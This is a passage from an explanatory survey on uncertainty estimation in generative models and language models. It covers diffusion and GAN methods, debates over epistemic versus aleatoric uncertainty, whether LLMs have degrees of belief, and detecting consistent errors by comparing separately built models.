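$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \underbrace{\tilde\beta_t I}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{b_t^2 \operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\varepsilon_w(x_t, t)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

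The first part of the uncertainty is random noise that the sampler adds at each step, however good the model is. The second is the variation in the predicted noise $\varepsilon_w$ across plausible weights $w$, multiplied by a known factor. FLARE tracks only the second part through all the steps, using a random selection of weights from every layer.

In a demonstration with nine clusters of points, a diffusion model sometimes produced points in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff and a last-layer approximation gave these points low uncertainty, while FLARE gave them high uncertainty. The other tests used artificial time series, so it isn't yet clear how much the last-layer approximation worsens the uncertainty estimates in a large image generator.

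### A discriminator that can withhold judgement

Mubashar and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks*, build uncertainty into a GAN's training. An ordinary discriminator that gives an image a 60% chance of being real must give it a 40% chance of being fake. Their discriminator outputs a belief function with separate values for "real" and "fake", such as 0.5 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 represents ignorance. They also change the generator to predict a range of possible values for each region of an image before producing the final picture.

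FID fell from 18.5 to 17.3 on celebrity faces, from 25.9 to 24.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8 to 29.1 on photographs of food. Diversity rose slightly on all three, and training took only about 1.5% longer. But the only baseline was DCGAN, a design from 2015, and both systems trained for just five passes through the data, on 64-by-64-pixel images. Mubashar and Cuzzolin left out newer methods to isolate the effect of their changes, so the results don't show whether the idea would improve a modern generator.

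It is also doubtful that the improvement comes from representing ignorance. If an image has a probability $p$ of being real, the discriminator's loss is lowest when its belief in "real" is $p$ and its belief in "fake" is $1-p$. These add up to 1 and leave nothing for ignorance, the same problem the random-set language model had. Changing only the discriminator gave the best FID on faces, 15.1, but less diversity than the standard GAN. Mubashar and Cuzzolin did not test whether the generator's ranges are wider where an image is faulty.

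### Uncertainty about how well a generator fits

A score such as FID is uncertain because training the same design again from different random starting weights would produce a different generator. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) proposes reporting this variation alongside the score. The variation matters in particle physics, for example, where researchers are exploring generators as a substitute for slow simulations and a small mismatch between the two could lead to a wrong conclusion about nature.

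They trained 30 diffusion models for each of four network depths on points arranged in eight clusters around a ring. For each model they drew a curve of precision against recall, and for each depth they reported the band that contained the middle 80% of the curves. The bands were narrowest with two or four blocks of layers and wider with one or eight. At four blocks, less training data gave wider bands, as one would expect if the bands reflect epistemic uncertainty.

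Morales and colleagues call their proposal a proof of concept, and few developers could train a large generator 30 times. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) rejects ensembles of diffusion models for this reason and instead estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network. The proposal by Morales and colleagues still exposes a gap in ordinary practice. Jazbec and colleagues, for instance, repeated their experiment three times with the same trained generators, so the variation they report doesn't include the effect of retraining.

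### When errors in science are manageable

In science, a generated output usually stands for something real, such as the shape of a protein, so it can be false. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which uses a diffusion model to predict the structures of proteins and other molecules, warned that it "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions". Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that such errors alone don't make a system unreliable. The dangerous ones, which he calls corrosive hallucinations, mislead later reasoning, and researchers have no method for telling where they are likely. Whether an error is corrosive depends partly on what people know about the model.

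AlphaFold 3 gives each part of a protein a confidence score called pLDDT. The score comes from an extra output of the network, trained on experimentally known structures to predict how far the model's structure is from the true one. This makes it more like a probe than an ensemble, although Rathkopf also describes it as agreement among repeated predictions. Regions with no fixed shape tend to get low scores and appear as loose strands, so biologists can see that those parts of the prediction are unreliable. According to Rathkopf, predictions with high scores have consistently matched later experiments.

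GenCast, a diffusion model for weather, produces many forecasts from different random seeds. If the forecasts typically differ from their average by two degrees, that average should typically be wrong by about two degrees. In tests, the spread of the forecasts nearly matched the error of their average.

Both systems get support from theory through their training data. AlphaFold learned from a curated archive of experimentally determined structures, and GenCast from weather records that combine observations with physical simulations. Rathkopf also points to the use of penalties during training to discourage impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms, but AlphaFold 3's developers dropped them when they adopted diffusion.

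One objection is that the real safeguard is experiments rather than confidence scores, because scientists can treat a model's output as a suggestion and test it. Rathkopf replies that people already act on GenCast's forecasts before they know the outcome, as when backcountry skiers plan their day.

He also criticises filters that discard every output unlike the training data. Aithal and colleagues removed 95% of hallucinations from artificial data with such a filter, but in science an output between known groups may be a discovery. The same objection applies to using FLARE to delete everything between clusters. A confidence score is better if it allows unusual outputs and flags only unreliable ones, but researchers can confirm this only where they can compare the score with experiments.

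Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how widely such scores are available. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026) describes a diffusion model that removes speckle from ultrasound images. The outputs of five versions of the model differed more on images with larger errors, often in small features that were not in the clean image. The researchers could check this because they had the clean images.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) tested a Laplace approximation on generators of three-dimensional molecules. The paper measured how much the predicted noise varied across plausible weights during the last tenth of the denoising steps. On QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, this uncertainty correlated at −0.28 with a molecule's stability, compared with −0.15 for a score based on the model's likelihood. Generating 20,000 molecules and keeping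 the 10,000 least uncertain raised stability by about 10% and chemical validity by about 5%.

However, replacing the Laplace approximation with equal random noise on every weight worked almost as well, with a correlation of −0.27. Seij and colleagues conclude that their score is closer to a measure of sensitivity than to epistemic uncertainty in the strict Bayesian sense. On GEOM-Drugs, a collection of larger, drug-like molecules, neither filtering by uncertainty nor filtering by likelihood meaningfully improved the results. Chemists who use such a generator for drugs still need rule-based checks and expensive simulations or laboratory tests to find its errors.

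## Objections to the concept of epistemic uncertainty

Seij and colleagues hesitated to call their score for molecules a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Other researchers have doubts about the concept itself. Some think the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is badly drawn, at least for chatbots. Others think a text predictor has no knowledge, and therefore nothing to be uncertain about.

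### Seven definitions and a learner with two models left

Kirchhof and colleagues collected the definitions in use and sorted them into seven schools of thought:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models the learner still thinks fit the data |
| Epistemic | How much those models disagree about the answer |
| Epistemic | How far the input lies from the training examples |
| Epistemic | Whatever remains of the total after subtracting aleatoric uncertainty |
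| Aleatoric | The risk that the best model of the chosen type would still have with unlimited data |
| Aleatoric | The variation in the true answer for a given input, leaving out errors due to too simple a type of model |
| Both | Labels that tell others which uncertainties someone intends to reduce |

These definitions conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a learner has to answer one yes/no question, and its data leave only two equally credible models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". The models disagree completely, so the entropy formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum. But if epistemic uncertainty is the number of models left, it is close to zero, because the learner has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1. If it is distance from the training data, it depends on how many training examples were near the question.

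Another learner has seen nothing and finds every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally credible. Its epistemic uncertainty is the highest possible when measured by the number of models it finds credible. The entropy formula gives it only $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits, so the two definitions rank the learners in opposite orders.

Both learners currently give "yes" a probability of 50%. After observing a single answer, the first learner would have nothing left to learn, whereas the second would raise its probability only to 2/3 after one "yes". Disagreement therefore measures how much a learner would learn from the next answer, while the number of models is closer to a measure of how much it has left to learn. Both are sensible things to measure, but using one name for them causes problems.

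Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty similarly disagree about model bias, the error that remains because a type of model is too simple. People who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error left by the best model of the chosen type count this bias as aleatoric, because more data won't remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it.

The label matters because it can affect what a developer tries next. If developers classify the trigram model's errors on "her mind" and "his mind" as irreducible uncertainty, they may never try a model that uses a longer context.

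### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Even someone who settles on one definition may be unable to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including ensembles and Laplace approximations. They computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Kirchhof and colleagues give the overall range as 0.8 to 0.999.

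A high correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't make the two concepts the same, just as height and weight are different even though tall people tend to be heavier. Some of the correlation is also real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so models have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human labellers, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

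Mucsányi and colleagues also paired the distance between an image's hidden features and those of the training images with the output entropy of an ordinary network. The correlation between these two separate estimators was only 0.15, so the researchers attribute the higher correlations to the formulas. However, the distance measure was the best detector of corrupted images only at the corruption level used to tune it, and lost that advantage at the next level. The tests also cover only image classifiers trained on plenty of data. Models trained on little data, whose epistemic uncertainty should be larger, might behave differently.

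The "epistemic" half of the formula may therefore add little to the total. Anyone who wants to use it for a particular purpose has to show that it serves that purpose better than plain entropy does.

### When the chatbot can ask

If a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't mentioned. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

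More training would not enable the chatbot to tell which date the user wants from the user's words alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But it also looks epistemic, because the chatbot can ask "In which country?" and one reply would settle the date. If the user replies "I don't know, my quiz sheet doesn't say", the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, at least until the chatbot has another useful question to ask. Kirchhof and colleagues take this argument from engineering, where Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that the labels only mark which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

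Kirchhof and colleagues propose three lines of research instead:

- **Underspecification uncertainty** would be a category for what the user has left out, whether a detail such as the country or the nature of the task. It arises during the conversation, so even a model trained on every fact in the world would face it.
- **Interactive learning** would teach a chatbot which follow-up questions to ask and when to stop, before the user loses patience.
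- **Output uncertainty** would put more into the answer than a percentage. The chatbot could name the competing answers, explain why it can't choose between them, and mention what would decide the matter.

In one cited test, the best model told ambiguous questions from clear ones with only 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current chatbots.

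They also concede that the two terms still convey the rough purpose of a method and remain useful for training, especially for choosing which examples to label next, if researchers define them each time. They accept that plain numbers are better than explanations when another program has to act on the output, for instance by withholding answers that score below a threshold. They also grant that a chatbot might learn from records of past conversations to ask standard questions, such as those needed to fill in a form, though it could still ask for something the user had already told it.

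The conversation example shows that the labels depend on the situation, but not that all uncertainties are alike. If the model has never seen somebody's birthday, asking the user what they mean won't help, but a search might. For the Harry Potter question, a search won't help, but asking the user might. A chatbot needs to identify which remedy fits, which it can do without classifying either uncertainty as "really" epistemic.

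### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two-way split with a definition that starts from a decision. Let $z$ be the unknown truth, $p$ the system's beliefs about it, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty is the loss that the system expects even if it takes the action that looks best:

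$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

If the action is to name one number and the loss is the squared error, $h$ is the variance. $h$ is the entropy when the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that distribution gave to the truth, so entropy is one measure among many and suits one kind of decision.

Under the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of 3, abstaining loses 1 point compared with a right answer, and a wrong answer loses 4. If the chatbot's best answer has a 90% chance of being right, it should answer, and its uncertainty is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. At 60%, answering would lose 1.6 points on average, so it should abstain, and its uncertainty is 1. Its uncertainty is also 1 at 10%, so for this decision a chatbot that is 60% sure is no better off than one that has no idea.

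The reducible part is the amount by which new information should lower the uncertainty:

$$\text{reducible} = h[p_{\text{now}}] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{\text{later}}]\big]$$

Suppose the chatbot that is 60% sure can run a search that always settles the question. The reducible fraction of its uncertainty is then 1. If the search finds the answer half the time and otherwise turns up nothing, the fraction is 0.5, and without a search tool it is 0. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the full split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty for unlimited new data. The split depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. This explains most of what is puzzling about the Harry Potter case, because whether the chatbot may ask the user is part of that policy.

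Nobody knows in advance what new data will show, so a system has to simulate the data with its own model, which may be wrong because it was trained on too little data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat the mutual information in the entropy formula as an estimate, often a bad one, of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They also attribute the entanglement of the two kinds of uncertainty to inaccurate estimation from limited data.

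In their experiments, choosing training examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next example will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when only a few labels are available. This fits the example of the learner with two models left, for which a single answer was so informative.

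The replacement needs a loss function, and Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that the right one can be hard to identify. For a medical triage tool, someone can probably write one down. A general assistant serves millions of people whose losses differ and who rarely state them, so its developers would have to choose one loss function for everybody or report probabilities and let users apply their own.

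### The claim that there is no knowledge to measure

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a different objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct reply to Kalai and colleagues. They argue that a transformer models associations between tokens and does not represent the world. It places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words occur together. A continuation that fits the pattern tends to be true where the training text is dense, but the model must always produce a next token, so where the text is sparse it fills the gap with something that only fits the pattern.

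On this view, a low token probability indicates that a continuation has little precedent, and a high one indicates that it is common or coherent. Neither measures confidence in a fact. Abstention is "just another token sequence", which the model produces in contexts that resemble those of earlier abstentions. Rewards can make that sequence more frequent, but they can't give the model a way to determine when it is appropriate, so Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that no reward will cure hallucination.

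It is true that token probabilities mix wording with facts, and that training with rewards cannot teach a model a birthday missing from its training text. But the claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is a weak objection, because the model can output "I don't know". The important question is whether it can do so at the right times.

If abstention followed only superficial cues, training a model to abstain more should not make its remaining answers much more accurate. In experiments by He and colleagues, this training did make them more accurate on average. The method was weakest on arbitrary facts, however, so the critics have a point about those.

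The argument also has an internal tension. If hallucinations occur where the training text is sparse, anything in the network that reflects this sparseness should help predict them. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that the network can't distinguish a weak pattern from a missing fact. That distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because both are reasons to check it.

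### Rivers, philosophers and an external check

The evidence for the structural view comes from an earlier paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The "oracle" is a checking program outside the language model. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of facts in three parts, such as a river, "flows through" and a state. The system works as follows:

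1. It retrieves the part of the graph that is relevant to the question.
2. The language model writes an answer.
3. Another program turns the answer into three-part claims.
4. The system releases the answer only if every claim is in the graph and breaks none of its rules, for instance that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 50.1% of questions about US rivers right unaided and 89.5% with retrieved passages. The system with the oracle got 89.1% right and gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't support. It got 89.0% right on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, and again gave no such false answers.

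The perfect record results largely from the test's design, because the graph that checks the answers also determines which ones are right. About 15% of the graph's attributes came from a language model, so some of its "facts" may be invented. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this, and that they assumed claims were extracted perfectly and ran each test only once.

The experiments also did not test rewards. Ackermann and Emanuilov studied learned abstention by fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced wrong answers. Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. But another copy, fine-tuned on the correct answers, got 8.5% right, down from 16.7% before training and below the 20% they gave for random guessing. Something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring, so this is weak evidence about what training can achieve. *TruthRL*, which changed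 only the reward, is a much better test, and hallucination fell sharply in its experiments.

The recommendation that follows from the oracle is still good for some uses. Ackermann and Emanuilov want hybrid systems in which the transformer supplies the language and a separate module determines what is true and when to abstain. As they point out, retrieval alone isn't enough, since a 2025 study found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated in 17–33% of cases.

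Kalai and colleagues would probably not object, because their own example of a system that avoids hallucination is very similar. But the oracle can't confirm anything missing from its graph, handle an ambiguous question such as "Which Colorado?", or check a conclusion that combines several facts.

### Do language models have degrees of confidence?

One objection is that a text predictor cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

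"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four tests for whether a model's internal representation counts as belief-like. The representation should be accurate on matters the model ought to know. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values. It should work the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

Existing probes have done badly on some of these tests. One kind was over 80% accurate at separating true statements from false ones, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Similarly, many error-detecting probes fail to transfer from one subject to another. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku are encouraging on the last test, since changing the model's "known answer" features changed whether it answered. However, those features track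 whether a name is familiar rather than whether a statement is true.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask the narrower question of whether models have credences, or degrees of confidence. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though nobody has shown this, and that the usual measurements might miss them even if they exist.

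A numerical example illustrates their argument about token probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives "Yes" 60%, synonyms such as "Sure" 10%, "Probably" 12%, "No" 10%, and unrelated tokens 8%. The probability of "Yes" alone suggests a confidence of 60%. Adding the synonyms makes it 70%, and counting only "Yes", its synonyms and "No" makes it $70/80 = 87.5\%$. None of these figures accounts for "Probably", and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 70% chance of writing "Yes" or a synonym. Rewording the question could change all the numbers.

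The other methods also have problems. The model's stated confidence is one random draw from several it might have stated. The spread of repeated answers depends on sampling settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the output is. Keeling and Street think that using the settings from training would correct this distortion, but they see no explanation for why the spread should reflect confidence in the first place.

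How much this objection matters depends on the purpose. For detecting errors, a score only has to predict them, and calibration and AUROC test that against known answers. The objection matters more for honesty, because a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. Its statement "I'm 70% sure" would then be useful but would not report any uncertainty of its own.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions would produce a higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking in some for a probability and in others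 for a decision, with the stakes expressed as a threshold, penalties for errors or a bet.

From a model's responses to some prompts, they inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For a yes/no decision $j$, the prediction was

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

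so a stronger belief can only push the decision in one direction. If the model had no consistent view of a case, no single number would predict its responses well. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80–95% of the time. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that had played no part in fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case brought no detectable improvement, and the probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measures of $z$.

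This only partly answers the worry about stated confidence. Keeling and Street mean a mental state that causes behaviour, and a number can predict behaviour without being such a state. The prompts also supplied the evidence for each case, so the study doesn't test whether a model recognises gaps in what it learned from training, and a model that was consistently sure of a wrong date would pass.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so two runs of the same model can end up with different beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes beliefs to a model only to the extent that they predict its behaviour, and warns that these beliefs depend on context far more than those of humans or animals do. A model may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

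### What a designer can keep

If the first objection is right and the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty has no single correct definition, developers should stop presenting the two as percentages that state separate facts about an answer. Penalties for errors, thresholds for abstaining and calibration don't need the split, so they are unaffected. Pair prediction also remains valid, because the quantity it measures is well defined whatever it is called. Developers would have to justify ensembles and Bayesian adapters by showing that they detect errors or choose useful training examples.

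Even if language models have no knowledge, their uncertainty signals can still predict errors, just as a barometer can help predict rain without having beliefs about the weather. The measured reduction in false answers after training with penalties also doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. However, readers would have to treat a model's stated confidence as a statistical forecast of error rather than as testimony, and developers would need to recheck it for each new subject and each new version of the model.

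A hospital could accept both objections and still build a cautious chatbot, using safeguards that don't depend on whether the model knows any medicine. It could check every drug dose against a database before the chatbot shows it, and use a sample of checked answers to decide how much confidence to require for its other answers.

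## Whether a model can detect the errors it makes consistently

Checking a drug dose against a database works even when the chatbot is confident that a wrong dose is right. Most other safeguards depend on some sign of uncertainty in the model, but some errors occur without any such sign.

Suppose two countries signed a treaty in 1848, and a model gives 1851 a probability of 99%. If we draw ten samples, there is about a 90% chance that all ten give 1851. When they do, the semantic entropy is 0 bits, the same as when the model consistently gives the correct year. A stated penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point for a correct one, doesn't make the model abstain either, because its confidence is above the 90% threshold that the penalty sets.

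Penalising wrong answers during training doesn't obviously help a model detect its consistent errors. If all ten sampled answers to a question are the same wrong answer, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. A reward for calibrated confidence can still work, because the samples may state different confidences and the least confident one loses least. But this training uses questions with known answers, so the important test is whether the model then recognises its consistent errors on questions that nobody has marked.

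### How common such errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the model's default answer. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

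They also tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error, using four models and two sets of short science and trivia questions. The AUROC ranges were:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
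| Probe plus a second model's hidden states, other question set | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, since the test includes only errors that don't vary between samples. The probes do worse on these errors than usual but still well above chance, which suggests that the hidden states contain information about more than consistency.

On hard questions, a model's agreement with itself can be almost no evidence that its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, only slightly below the error rate of about 52% for its majority answers across all the questions.

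Some of that agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Reordering the options or rewording the question can therefore expose some errors that plain resampling misses.

### Asking models from other companies

A model that is sure of 1851 may be alone in that belief. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of separately built models. They convert each answer into an embedding and use the angle between two embeddings to measure how similar the answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical. If $r$ and $r'$ are two answers from the target model, $q$ is an answer from another model and $s$ is the similarity, then

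$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, r')], \qquad \text{total} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, q)]$$

The extra disagreement with other models is the total minus the self-disagreement. To simplify, let the similarity between two answers be 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. The target answers 1851 every time, so its self-disagreement is 0. If four other models consistently answer 1848, 1848, 1849 and 1851, only one of the four matches the target, so the total is 0.75. Since the self-disagreement is 0, all of this is extra disagreement.

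Hamidieh and colleagues call the self-disagreement aleatoric and the extra disagreement epistemic, but those names don't fit the usual definitions well. When a model guesses an unknown birthday, its answers vary only because it lacks the information, yet that variation is labelled aleatoric. If the other models guess just as evenly, the extra disagreement is zero. The total avoids this problem because it only measures how much the target's answers differ from the other models'.

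They pooled answers from all their tasks and sorted them by self-disagreement. Among the answers where the target looked most certain, wrong ones had more extra disagreement than right ones, and this also held for the most certain 5%. This is probably because a factual question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that answer correctly agree with each other, while models that answer incorrectly give a variety of answers. The difference faded as self-disagreement grew, probably because when the target's own answers vary, they differ from other models' answers whether or not the target is right.

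The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, school mathematics, translation from German to English, and news summaries, with 100 prompts each. The five models came from five different companies and had 7 to 9 billion parameters each. A larger model judged the answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used ten answers in both cases, either all from one model or two from each of the five.

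The total gave a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The average rose from 0.58 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, from 0.66 to 0.80 on questions about a passage, and from 0.77 to 0.82 on trivia. With all tasks and models pooled, the gain was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.75. Some individual results got worse. Llama's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.73 to 0.63, probably because Llama was the most accurate of the five models on that task and the weaker ones disagreed with its right answers.

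The smallest gain, from 0.53 to 0.56, was on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers. Another possible reason is that models trained on the same web text are likely to share common misconceptions.

Using the total improved abstention modestly. When each method withheld its most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 0.3 to 3 percentage points higher with the total on eight tasks, and slightly lower on mathematics and TruthfulQA.

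On one graphics processor, the five models took 392 seconds for a set of trivia questions, compared with 244 for a single model, because the system had to load each model in turn. With five processors they took about 78 seconds. Drawing more samples from one model was less effective than using all five. Going from 5 to 20 samples raised Llama's AUROC on trivia from 0.78 to 0.81, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The small models also improved error detection for Qwen2.5-32B, so the added models needn't be as strong as the one being checked.

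Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried more complex ways of choosing the models, but that taking models from different companies worked best. Noisy copies of the target model helped less, which fits the earlier worry about ensembles built on one base model.

### When separately built models share an error

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models make. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this, and other researchers have measured how often it happens.

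*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in 130 models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed 160 questions from one large test, and on one of them, every model picked the same wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

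Tan and colleagues give a much more hopeful figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' percentages, which cover only questions that both models got wrong and come from tests with only a few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including on questions that Llama answered correctly, and the models answered in free text.

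When enough models attempt a problem, at least one usually solves it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those 17. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would have shown that at least some were wrong.

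Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a harder case, in which two models each judge whether a given claim is true. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At 20% error rates, those correlations imply that both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. The measured shares were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse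 than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Choosing a second model from another company therefore made little difference in this test. However, two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim necessarily agree, while on an open question they can give different wrong answers.

The same researchers describe a check that needs no answer key. If a model agrees that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72, one of its answers must be wrong. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed 30–78% of the errors that two models' answers shared. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check could not distinguish their errors from knowledge.

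### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training might teach a model to recognise its repeated errors without outside help. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches. They added a LoRA adapter and a linear probe to each of ten open-weight models, and trained these to predict, before the model answered, how much probability it would put on the right option. The multiple-choice questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers tested the models on whole topics left out of training.

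On those topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

The 0.73 could arise because the predictions track accuracy itself, or they might instead track consistency, which Yax and colleagues define as one minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answer distribution to the maximum possible entropy. Accuracy and consistency are usually correlated, but they differ when a model strongly favors a wrong answer. If a model assigns 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

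On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted success on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But the arithmetic test questions, on easy multiplication, were similar to the training questions, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

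Yax and colleagues think the models learn two skills. One is judging how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject. The other is remembering how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also do. Only the second can detect an error the model makes consistently, and it hardly transfers to other kinds of question. This may be why the confidence training by Damani and colleagues worked less well on unfamiliar sets of questions.

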